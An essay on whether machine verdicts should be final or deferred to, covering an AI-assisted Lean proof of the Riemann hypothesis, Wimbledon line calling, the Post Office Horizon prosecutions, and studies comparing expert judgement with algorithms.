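The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained finality in *The Concept of Law* (1961) with the example of a game that acquires an official scorer. The scorer's rulings are final, but the scoring rule stays the same, and the scorer can misapply it. Players can truthfully say that a ruling was wrong, although the score stands. If a ruling could never be wrong, they would be playing a different game, in which a goal is whatever the scorer says it is. Hart called that game "scorer's discretion". Robert Jackson, a justice of the United States Supreme Court, had made a similar point in 1953 when he wrote that the court's judges were infallible only because they were final.

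A final ruling settles the question within the game. A verdict that isn't final can also be beyond challenge in practice, if people may legally contest it but lack the documents, money or expertise. This is harder to notice because it isn't written in any rule.

### A proof too long to read

Mathematical proof is the best case for a machine whose verdict deserves to stand. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function,

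ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers where this sum has no finite value. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½, which has precise consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed.

Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it. Reading one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. Mathematicians still accepted the proof within a day, because checking a proof is much simpler than finding one. To find two factors of 8,051 you might have to try many numbers, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 without knowing how someone found the factors. Similarly, a small part of Lean called the kernel checks whether each step of a proof follows from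 earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The result does not depend on whether the steps came from a person, an AI or a lucky guess.

According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof, which several separately written checkers accepted. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the number theorist Rubinstein reports rerunning the checks on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files passed Lean's kernel, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on. On 25 November a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which Rubinstein's team confirmed with six kernels.

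This makes a verdict highly checkable, but not infallible. The release notes for a July 2026 update (Lean, 2026) describe a fault that let malicious code make the kernel accept any theorem, including a false one. The fault came to light through a claimed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number, and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. According to *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the verification specialist Ramana Kumar posted an AI-assisted disproof on 25 July, then discovered that the same method would make Lean accept any false statement. Another researcher, Kiran Gopinathan, reduced the problem to a short example and reported it on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix ready about an hour later.

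The episode explains why mathematicians used so many checkers in November. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, points out that a fault in one program is unlikely to recur in another that somebody else wrote in a different language. Two of the checkers used on Alpöge's proof also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, given the usual assumptions of set theory. Anyone who still doubts the Riemann hypothesis can download the files and run their own checker. The verdict is still open to challenge, and challenges fail because the proof is correct.

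Even so, running the check can take equipment that few people own. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about mathematics in Lean, describes an attempt to compile an earlier Anthropic proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had 13 million lines. The blogger's computer ran out of memory. The code compiled after Anthropic lent access to a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and until then the blogger had refused to vouch for the proof. Even when anyone can check a verdict in principle, they may in practice need help from the organisation that issued it.

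### What people still have to confirm

A proof checker establishes that a formal statement follows from certain axioms. People must confirm that the statement means what they think it means. Xena gives a short example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. A careless user might write that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No correct proof of it exists. The opposite mistake, writing a statement weaker than the intended one, is more dangerous because a proof of it may pass every check and leave the real problem open.

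In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the main result of the paper it accompanies. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

The Riemann hypothesis was unusually safe in this respect. Loeffler and Stoll published a formal statement of it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the wording to suit Alpöge's argument. In ordinary language, the statement in Mathlib is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the library assigns an arbitrary one there. Excluding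 1 keeps that choice from affecting the hypothesis. Experts in number theory had examined the statement, and in November two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

Other statements are much harder to examine. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math published a computer-checked proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of an area of algebra. To be sure what had been proved, a person would need to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully.

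People also have to check the axioms, because Lean lets a user add new ones, which the kernel accepts without proof. If somebody added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, a one-line "proof" of it would pass. Rubinstein therefore listed every axiom Alpöge's theorems depend on and found only Lean's three standard ones, which mathematicians who use Lean ordinarily rely on.

Mathematicians can also know that a theorem is true without understanding why. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November still assumes thirteen hypotheses without proving them, although the Lean code covers them. For a while at least, mathematicians could be sure of a result whose argument none of them could have presented from start to finish.

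### Why this certainty does not extend to conclusions from data

A definition fixes what the zeta function is. A tax record, by contrast, describes something that exists independently of the record, and the description may be inaccurate. Suppose HMRC had turned its reasoning about Child Benefit into a formal argument:

1. Anyone who flew out of Britain and has no recorded return within 12 weeks lives abroad.
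2. Simon Pilbrow flew out of Britain and has no recorded return within 12 weeks.
3. So Simon Pilbrow lives abroad.

The first premise is false, but examining the logic would not reveal this. A proof checker would accept the argument because its conclusion follows from its premises. Brian Cantwell Smith described this gap between a specification and the world after the false alarm at Thule.

HMRC could make the premise more realistic by writing that 95% of such people live abroad. It could then conclude only that Pilbrow probably lives abroad, assuming he is typical of the group, and a boarding pass from Vienna would overturn that conclusion. New information can make a reasonable conclusion from data unreasonable, but a theorem that follows from Lean's three axioms still follows from them whatever else people learn.

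Statistical guarantees have the same limit. A mathematician can prove that a method of calculating a margin of uncertainty will capture the true average in 95% of random samples, but not that the patients who came to a particular hospital are a random sample of any population.

Parts of a data analysis can still be checked, and checking them is very useful. Anyone with the records and the code can rerun the calculation, as Gao and Xiao's agents did for ten management papers. Checking a claim about the world also requires evidence that does not come through the machine, such as a telephone call to the family or a count of the money in the till.

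### A line call that nobody may overrule

In 2025 the Wimbledon tennis championships replaced line judges with electronic line calling. Cameras track the ball, and a computer calculates where it bounced and plays a recorded voice if it landed out. Players cannot challenge these calls, and the umpire cannot overrule them. If the system fails to make a call, the umpire makes it. If the umpire could not tell where the ball landed, the players replay the point.

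On 6 July, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning a game at 4–4 in the first set against Britain's Sonay Kartal. Kartal hit a ball that television replays showed landing beyond the baseline, but the system did not call it out. The umpire stopped play, consulted other officials by telephone and ordered a replay of the point. Kartal won the replayed point and then the game. Pavlyuchenkova, who eventually won the match, complained to the umpire that they had stolen the game from her. The All England Club, which runs the tournament, then discovered that operators had mistakenly switched off the tracking on part of the court. The system had missed three balls during that game. Nobody had told the umpire about the fault, but he had called two of them himself. Pavlyuchenkova said afterwards that he had also seen the third land out.

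Without line judges, silence means the ball was in, so a switched-off system produces the same output as a working one that has judged every ball in. HMRC's process had a similar weakness, since a record an airline never supplied looked the same as a flight nobody took.

The umpire had the power to call the ball out because the system had failed. But an umpire can use this power only after realising that the system has failed, and often the clearest sign is the umpire's own view of the ball, which has no authority while the system is working. The club responded by removing the operators' ability to switch off the tracking. That prevents a repeat of this mistake, but the system can fail in other ways. Two days later, in a quarter-final between Taylor Fritz and Karen Khachanov, it announced a "fault", a call that applies only to serves, in the middle of a rally. The umpire had the players replay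 the point.

Rules can also make a machine's call final even when there is physical evidence against it. On clay courts the ball leaves a mark, which umpires used to inspect. At the Madrid Open in April 2025, Alexander Zverev disagreed with an electronic call and photographed the mark with his phone. The umpire warned him for unsportsmanlike conduct. Zverev may have been wrong about the ball, because a mark on clay can mislead too, but under the rules the mark could no longer change the call.

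Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists of science at Cardiff University, examined an earlier form of the technology in *You Cannot Be Serious!* (2008). Players could then appeal to the Hawk-Eye tracking system, which showed an animation of the ball landing on or beside the line. They pointed out that the animation was a reconstruction, although viewers could easily mistake it for a picture of what had happened. A ball travelling at 30 metres per second moves 30 centimetres between the frames of a camera taking 100 pictures a second, so the computer must usually estimate the bounce from the ball's positions before and after it. The ball also flattens and skids when it lands, and a painted line has a slightly ragged edge.

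Hawk-Eye's makers gave its average error as 3.6 millimetres. In the 2007 Wimbledon final between Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal, the system showed a disputed ball as in by one millimetre. If the errors follow a bell curve with that average, their standard deviation is about 4.5 millimetres, and a ball shown one millimetre in would have been out about 41% of the time, compared with about 1% for a ball shown ten millimetres in. The animation looked equally definite in both cases. Collins and Evans wanted broadcasters to show the uncertainty, so that the public would learn something about measurement instead of overestimating what technology can settle. Tracking has improved since then, which reduces the number of balls that are too close to call but does not eliminate them.

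Cricket treats the same problem differently from tennis, which gives every close call to the machine. If the fielding side asks for a review and the tracking system projects that the ball would only have clipped the wicket, the human umpire's original decision stands. Both rules are defensible because a match has to end and players accept the rules before they start. The errors are also small and favour neither player systematically, and only a point is at stake. A good case for finality in sport therefore doesn't depend on the machine always being right. It also gives little support to finality in a criminal court, where a wrong verdict can send someone to prison.

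### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 the state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Between then and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches, of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases involving Horizon. The Post Office itself brought about 700 of these prosecutions.

Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much money a branch should have. If a branch started with £10,000 in cash, took in £6,000 and paid out £9,000, Horizon would calculate that it should have £7,000. If the sub-postmaster counted only £5,000, there was a shortfall of £2,000. The shortfall could have several causes. Somebody might have stolen the money or given a customer too much change, or Horizon might have recorded a transaction wrongly. But the Post Office generally treated the shortfall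 as the sub-postmaster's debt.

One fault in Horizon shows how honest people could end up owing thousands. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, a sub-postmaster tried to record a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen appeared to freeze, so she pressed Enter repeatedly. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, for a total of £32,000, so she appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu later found that the same thing had happened in dozens of other branches over several years.

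The software gave sub-postmasters no way to register a dispute. At the end of an accounting period they had to make up any shortfall or accept it as a debt before they could carry on trading. Some entered false figures to make the accounts balance, hoping that the error would correct itself, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. Staff on the telephone helpline told many callers that nobody else was having such problems. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, saw a shortfall of about £2,000 double while she followed the helpline's instructions. The Post Office charged her with stealing £36,000, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. She pleaded guilty to false accounting so that the Post Office would drop the theft charge.

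Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, fought the Post Office's charge that she had stolen about £74,000. Before her trial in October 2010, her lawyers repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's records so that their expert could look for faults, but the judges refused to stop the case over records the Post Office had not supplied. The prosecution relied on evidence from a Fujitsu engineer. Weeks before the trial, Fujitsu and Post Office staff had discussed a fault that caused incorrect balances, and their notes mentioned that it could affect legal cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures. Nobody told Misra's lawyers about the fault. The jury convicted her, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

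The Post Office often defended Horizon by pointing out that it handled enormous numbers of transactions without trouble. This was true, but overall reliability does not show that a particular shortfall is real. Suppose that 12,000 branches each produce accounts once a month, or 144,000 sets a year, and that software creates a large false shortfall in one of every thousand. Horizon would be right 99.9% of the time and still produce 144 false shortfalls a year. If thefts and serious mistakes caused another 144, half of the large shortfalls that investigators saw would be false. The share is this high because investigators look at branches with shortfalls, where the errors are concentrated, rather than at a random sample.

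The verdicts began to be overturned after people outside the Post Office saw the records. Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster from Wales, led a group of 555 claimants who sued the Post Office. After initial resistance, it had to give them Fujitsu's log of known errors, and experts for both sides examined 29 suspected bugs. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version of Horizon had not been remotely robust and that Fujitsu's staff had been able to change branch accounts without the sub-postmasters' knowledge, which the Post Office had long said was impossible. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Hamilton's and Misra's, and in 2024 Parliament took the unusual step of overturning most of the rest by legislation. A public inquiry reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

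### How the law treated computers as reliable

English law once required prosecutors to show that a computer was working. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a statement in a computer document could be used as evidence only if there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made it inaccurate. The computer also had to have been operating properly at the time, or any fault had to be one that could not have affected the document. The Ministry of Justice sets out this wording in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a request for views on the law.

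In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended abolishing section 69 without replacing it, partly because people often relied on printouts from computers they did not control and could not vouch for. The Commission also accepted the view that most computer errors are either obvious at once or result from a person typing in wrong data, which section 69 did nothing to prevent. The double entries at Dalmellington fitted neither description, because the sub-postmaster's instructions were reasonable and Horizon gave her no sign that it had carried them out four times.

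Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and from 2000 the courts presumed that a computer had been operating correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. If a defendant could show that the software might have been faulty, the prosecution had to prove that it had worked. The law therefore allowed defendants to challenge Horizon's figures, but the evidence they needed was in error logs that Fujitsu and the Post Office controlled. To persuade a judge to order the release of a log, a defendant usually had to give a specific reason to suspect a fault, which was hard to find without the log. Sub-postmasters could see only their own branch's screens and receipts, and most could not afford an expert. Lee Castleton, who represented himself in a civil case over a shortfall of about £26,000, lost in 2007 and faced a bill of more than £300,000 for the Post Office's legal costs.

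The presumption also relies on a crude idea of what it means for a computer to work. A broken kitchen scale tends to give wrong weights all day. But large programs contain many faults that only take effect in rare circumstances, so Horizon could work perfectly for one customer and fail for the next. A witness may be right that a system was running normally on a certain day even if one of that day's entries is false.

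Section 69 would probably not have saved the sub-postmasters. In *R v Shephard* (1993) the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a witness could satisfy the section without being a computer expert, as long as they were familiar with how the machine operated. In that case a store detective had given evidence about the shop's tills. The Post Office would probably have found an employee willing to give a similar assurance about Horizon. Prosecutors already had a duty to disclose material that could help the defence, and the Court of Appeal's main criticism in 2021 was that the Post Office had failed to do so. But the old rule would have obliged the Post Office to make a positive claim about Horizon in every contested case, and defence lawyers could have questioned a witness about that claim.

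### Attempts to change the presumption

The Ministry of Justice opened its call for evidence in January 2025. In the foreword, Sarah Sackman, then a justice minister, summed up the existing rule as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. The ministry asked whether this presumption was still suitable, how hard it was to rebut and what could replace it. The call closed on 15 April 2025, but by early September 2026 the ministry had not added the promised summary of responses to its page. Members of the House of Lords proposed amendments on computer evidence in February and March 2026.

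The government is cautious because trials could become much slower if prosecutors had to prove every device reliable. This concern is serious because computer evidence features in a large share of fraud and sexual offence cases. *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* also mentions driving offences, which courts deal with in great numbers. If any motorist could demand a full investigation of the software in a speed camera, guilty drivers would have a strong incentive to do so. Delays also harm people, including defendants who spend months in prison awaiting trial.

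The ministry suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud-detection program. It would leave out evidence that a device merely captures or records, in which it included text messages, photographs, breathalyser readouts and reports of a mobile phone's contents. The distinction works well for text messages, where the main question is what a person wrote, but less well for a breathalyser, which calculates the amount of alcohol from a physical measurement. A better reason for treating breathalysers leniently is that officials test and approve each type of device before the police can use it, and that the device does one narrow job that others can retest.

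Reformers have proposed that only doubtful systems should need a full examination. The barrister Paul Marshall and several computer scientists and lawyers set out a two-stage version of this idea in *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021). A party relying on computer evidence would first hand over documents that a well-run organisation should already have, such as its list of known faults, record of software changes and any audit results. If these gave no cause for concern, the evidence could go in without further argument. If they revealed a relevant fault, or the party could not produce them, the party would have to prove that the evidence was sound.

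This answers much of the government's objection, because the first stage costs little for a standard device whose maker can prepare one set of documents for thousands of cases. It would also have given Misra the list of known faults without requiring her to name a fault first. But an organisation may not know about the faults in its system, or may leave them off the list, as a dishonest prosecutor could under any rule. A list of known bugs is also less informative about a machine-learning system, which can be wrong about a person even when every line of its code is correct. A court would need to know how often such a system is wrong in cases like the defendant's, and what data was used to measure that error rate.

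Software is also starting to affect which documents the defence receives. Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process* describes British government plans to introduce AI nationwide by 2027 to sort and summarise the material police gather. The case for this is strong, since a single fraud investigation can involve more than four million documents, too many for any team of officers to read carefully. Rebecca Smart, a criminal lawyer, warned that courts might come to treat faulty outputs as "neutral and unchallengeable". The danger is greatest when the program overlooks something. A defendant knows to dispute a false accusation, but if software marks an error log as irrelevant and no officer checks it, the defence may never learn that the log exists.

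## Whether a person should give way to a more accurate machine

The fourth step in the case for replacing human judgement with a machine's is that people should set aside their own judgement when a more accurate source is available. A defender can admit that a program misreads one scan in ten and still argue that a doctor who misreads one in four should accept its readings.

Philosophers discussed whether people should defer to human experts before they applied the question to AI. Preemption is the view that an authority's verdict should replace your own reasons for believing or doubting a claim. On this view, if a skin specialist tells you a mole is harmless, its odd colour and the article you read about moles no longer count. On the total evidence view, you should weigh the specialist's verdict together with your other reasons, although it may be far stronger than all of them combined.

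### The track-record argument

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz devised the idea of preemption to explain how an authority's orders can bind people. Linda Zagzebski then applied it to belief, in a theory that *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) treats as the classic one in the field. The main argument for it concerns track records:

1. On a certain kind of question, the source is right more often than you are.
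2. If you adopt its verdict every time, you will be right as often as it is.
3. If you sometimes follow your own verdict instead, you will be right less often than it is.
4. So you should adopt its verdict every time, and your own reasons should play no part.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) thinks that some AI systems could be epistemic authorities, provided that authority depends on being in a better position to know and doesn't require having beliefs or meaning to communicate them. "AI preemptionism" is the view that such a system's output should replace the user's own reasons. Lange sees the appeal of this view, since a narrow system doesn't get tired and can improve faster than a person. Lange also mentions that AI works without social or economic pressures, but this is less convincing because the companies that build and use it face both.

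The third premise is true of people who depart from the source at random, or whenever they happen to disagree with it, but not of people who can tell which of its verdicts are likely to be wrong.

### What the less accurate opinion adds

Suppose a machine and a doctor each answer the same yes-or-no question about 1,000 scans, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. The machine is right 90% of the time and the doctor 75%. Their errors are independent, so the doctor is just as likely to be wrong on the scans the machine gets wrong as on the rest.

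| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 675 | 75 |
| Doctor wrong | 225 | 25 |

The doctor and the machine disagree about 300 scans, and the machine is right about 225 of those, or 75%. They agree about the other 700 and are right about 675 of those, or 96%. The machine's answer is therefore more likely to be right whatever the doctor thinks, and the track-record argument holds so far. If she followed her own opinion in a random third of the disagreements, she would correct 25 of the machine's errors and introduce 75 new ones, lowering accuracy from 90% to 85%.

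Her opinion still changes how confident she should be, however, and this can help the hospital find the machine's errors. The 300 disagreements contain 75 of the machine's 100 errors. Suppose the hospital has a slow but perfect test and has time to use it on 300 patients. Testing the patients in dispute would raise accuracy to 97.5%, while testing 300 at random would raise it only to about 93%. The hospital could not identify the disputed cases if the doctor had stopped forming her own opinions.

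Agreement between the doctor and the machine is weaker evidence that they are right if blurred scans mislead them both, or if she looks at the machine's answer before making up her mind. The same is true of agreement between language models that share errors.

### Lange's objections to preemption

Critics of preemption have long pointed out that authorities don't know everything and may lack a reason that a layperson has. Lange argues that AI makes this problem worse by seeming infallible. People who know how well a system usually performs may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. For example, a patient might not mention an old rib injury because she thinks the software can detect it on the scan.

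Lange's next objection is about entrenchment, and builds on work by Jennifer Lackey. If members of a cult replace their own reasons with their leader's word, they have no way to discover that the leader is a fraud. Lange worries that AI systems that choose what people read could also shape the evidence people use to judge those systems. Lange adds that AI shows no hesitation or self-doubt and gives no reasoning that a user could follow. This describes an image classifier better than recent language models, which can express doubt and set out an argument. Users can at least check that argument for mistakes, though a wrong answer may come with a persuasive argument.

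The remaining objection is that people who give up their own reasons may get none in return. Many systems output a diagnosis without a reason. Suppose a doctor adopts such a diagnosis and drops her own reasoning, and the hospital then discovers that the software has been misreading images from a new scanner. She must withdraw the diagnosis and has none of her own to go back to.

A preemptionist has a decent answer to the worries about infallibility and entrenchment. Both worries concern people who trust a bad source, or who trust a good one on matters it knows nothing about, whereas preemption applies only to sources that are better placed to judge. Constantin and Grundmann, who defend preemption for human authorities, also allow evidence against a source's credibility to cancel its authority. But people need reasons of their own to find such evidence, and the answer does not help the doctor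 who has lost her diagnosis.

### Four conditions for withholding deference

Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, in which the output of a reliable system is a weighty reason that the user combines with others. In practice, the user defers by default and withholds or reconsiders deference under any of four conditions:

1. The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system, for example if software tested on adults is reading a child's scan.
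2. Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same mistake.
3. A person or another system of comparable reliability disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Arithmetic supports the third condition. If two independent sources are each right 90% of the time and disagree on a yes-or-no question, each has a 50% chance of being right. The doctor who is right 75% of the time does not count as comparable, so her disagreement alone would not meet the condition.

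A preemptionist could accept the first three conditions almost unchanged, because they concern how far the source deserves trust. Only the fourth lets the user weigh their own evidence about the patient. Lange's rule is therefore closer to preemption than it first appears. When none of the conditions applies, the user defers, and the rule gives no role to ordinary disagreement, which the hospital could have used to identify the 300 patients to test. Lange's general definition treats the output as one reason among others, so it allows such disagreement to count.

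Lange claims that this view has practical advantages. Professionals who have to watch for the four conditions will keep more of their skill, and the need for someone to notice errors is a reason for human oversight that does not depend on politics or morals. Experiments are needed to find out whether people notice more errors than they introduce. Lange also concedes that few current systems meet the standard for default deference, and thinks that well-tested programs for reading medical images come closest.

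Accuracy may not be the only aim, either. In *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare* (2026), Lange argues that letting a chatbot's verdict replace one's own reasons is especially harmful in psychotherapy, because therapy is meant to develop self-knowledge and critical reflection. A patient who accepted an accurate account of his motives just because a machine gave it would miss much of the point of the treatment. Weizenbaum similarly doubted that therapy by machine deserved to be called a cure.

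### The broken leg

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a reason to overrule a formula. A formula predicts with 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. You then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula doesn't take broken legs into account, so nobody sensible would stick with its prediction.

The doctor may sometimes have a fact like this. Suppose the machine reports a tumour, and the patient tells her about an old operation that often leaves a similar shadow. Suppose she would be 20 times as likely to hear this if the machine were wrong as if it were right. The machine's 90% record means odds of 9 to 1 in its favour. Dividing by 20 gives odds of 0.45 to 1, so the chance that the machine is right falls to 0.45 / 1.45, or about 31%. She should now reject its answer, even though it is the better judge of scans in general.

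By the same calculation, such a fact lowers the chance that the machine is right from 90% to 50% only if the fact is nine times as likely when the machine is wrong as when it is right. A fact that is only twice as likely lowers the chance to 82%. Three independent facts of that strength lower it to 53%, so the machine is still more likely to be right than wrong. Lange's fourth condition requires only that the system plausibly missed the user's reason, so it also needs a test of how strong that reason is.

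In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that professionals who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and overturn more correct predictions than wrong ones. One likely reason is that any case contains dozens of details the formula ignores, and someone who dislikes its answer can usually find one that seems to matter. Another is that people tend to judge a fact by how well it fits the exception they have in mind, and forget to ask how often it turns up when the formula is right. The doctor may remember one patient whose scar led the software to a wrong diagnosis, but not the 40 patients with similar scars whom it diagnosed correctly. If she believes such a scar is 20 times as likely when the software is wrong as when it is right, and the true figure is two, she will overrule a diagnosis that was 82% likely to be right before she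 considered the scar and is still probably right.

A broken leg is also unusually good evidence. Anybody can see the cast, and it obviously makes a trip to the cinema difficult. A defendant's shifty manner or a job applicant's firm handshake has neither advantage.

With a modern language model, the doctor can often mention the operation and ask again, which Lange recommends as one way to bring a user's reasons back in. This removes part of the human advantage, because the machine can now use the fact too. The doctor still has an advantage with facts she finds hard to put into words and facts she would discover only by asking the patient another question.

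### Formulas against experts

Researchers have compared formulas with experts for about a century. Grove and Meehl (1996) review the results in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the earliest comparison they know of, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess took the records of 3,000 prisoners paroled in Illinois and counted favourable and unfavourable factors from a list of 21, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this crude tally at predicting who would succeed on parole and markedly worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the tally gave a prediction for everyone.

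In a 1943 study, counsellors and an equation each predicted the grades of new college students. The equation used only school grades and an aptitude test. The counsellors also had personality and interest tests, an eight-page form on each student's background and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, but were significantly worse at predicting men's.

Meehl's book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) gathered about 20 such studies. In a later count that corrected one of them, the formula did at least as well as the experts in every case. Grove and colleagues then analysed 136 studies of health and human behaviour, on subjects from diagnosis to bankruptcy, and published the full analysis in 2000. Grove and Meehl report that the formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, roughly equal to the experts in 64, and clearly less accurate in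 eight. "Clearly" meant a gap about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The formula never had more information than the experts, and in most studies it had less. The experts' experience and professional training made little difference to how they compared with the formula.

The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, so Grove and Meehl could not identify a field in which people reliably do better. They attributed the exceptions to chance and to the experts having extra information. But in more than half the studies, the formula was not clearly more accurate than the experts. An organisation might still prefer the formula in such cases because it costs less, but that is a separate argument from its track record.

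These studies tested how people combine information, and people had often supplied that information. A 1941 study used a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some of the items were highly subjective judgements about a patient's character. The scale identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff identified 52%. Human impressions were useful in that study, but a fixed rule made better use of them than the staff did.

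### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Most of these studies compared people with formulas. Studies in which people see the formula's answer and may overrule it are more useful for the track-record argument. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from facts such as age and criminal record, and recommended release or detention. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the judges overruled it 18% of the time. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

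Some of these judges may have agreed with the algorithm about the risks but wanted to release more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared the amount of misconduct under each judge's decisions with the amount expected if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

This comparison is very hard to make because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues got round this by using the court's rota, which assigned judges almost at random to defendants who came in at the same time. Judges therefore saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. The researchers traced how misconduct changed from stricter to more lenient judges, and used this to estimate what would have happened if a judge had released everyone below a given risk score.

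On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% would have done no worse by choosing at random whom to release. The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and their decisions were also fairer.

The successful judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the weaker judges, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the successful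 judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money. The successful judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

People can sometimes recognise when an unusual fact makes an algorithm's prediction wrong, but most of these judges could not do so reliably. A court that made the algorithm binding would reduce misconduct overall but lose what its best judges contribute. The court would have to identify those judges to let only them overrule the algorithm, and their age, politics and years of experience would not help much.

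Angelova and colleagues also review studies of overrides in other fields, which had mixed results. Managers who often overruled a hiring test ended up with worse employees. When doctors departed from the guidelines for a common heart rhythm disorder, most of their departures had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, which might mean that experts know when a guideline doesn't fit.

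### People and AI working together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyses 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, a person and an AI together did better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two alone, contrary to what many organisations assume. Combining them tended to improve on the person's results when the person was more accurate, and to worsen the AI's results when the AI was. The losses were mostly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

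The worked example shows how a loss can arise. The doctor backs her own judgement in a third of the disagreements, which lowers accuracy from the machine's 90% to 85%, although that is still better than her own 75%. But the experiments in the review tested systems now several generations old, so its averages describe how people used those systems. Newer results suggest that the outcome depends heavily on how people and machines divide the work.

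For *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. When language models were given the same descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted those models named one in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. Users often left out important details and did not always take up a correct suggestion. So a machine's accuracy when tested alone does not show how accurate its users will be.

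MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, split the work between AI software and radiologists. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software first scored each mammogram and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read those with low scores and two read those with the highest. Results from about 106,000 women, published in 2025, showed that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, with 44% fewer readings by radiologists in the AI group. A 2026 follow-up report found that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light between screenings in the AI group, against 1.76 in the standard group, so the lighter workload had not led to more missed cancers. The higher detection rate alone could not show this, because the extra cancers might all have been harmless.

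In the Swedish trial, the hospital decided in advance how the software's score would direct the radiologists' attention, much as disagreement determined which patients to test in the worked example. Nobody had to decide from scratch whether to trust the software on each scan. No group in the trial used the software alone, so the results can't show how much the radiologists added.

### Where accuracy stands now

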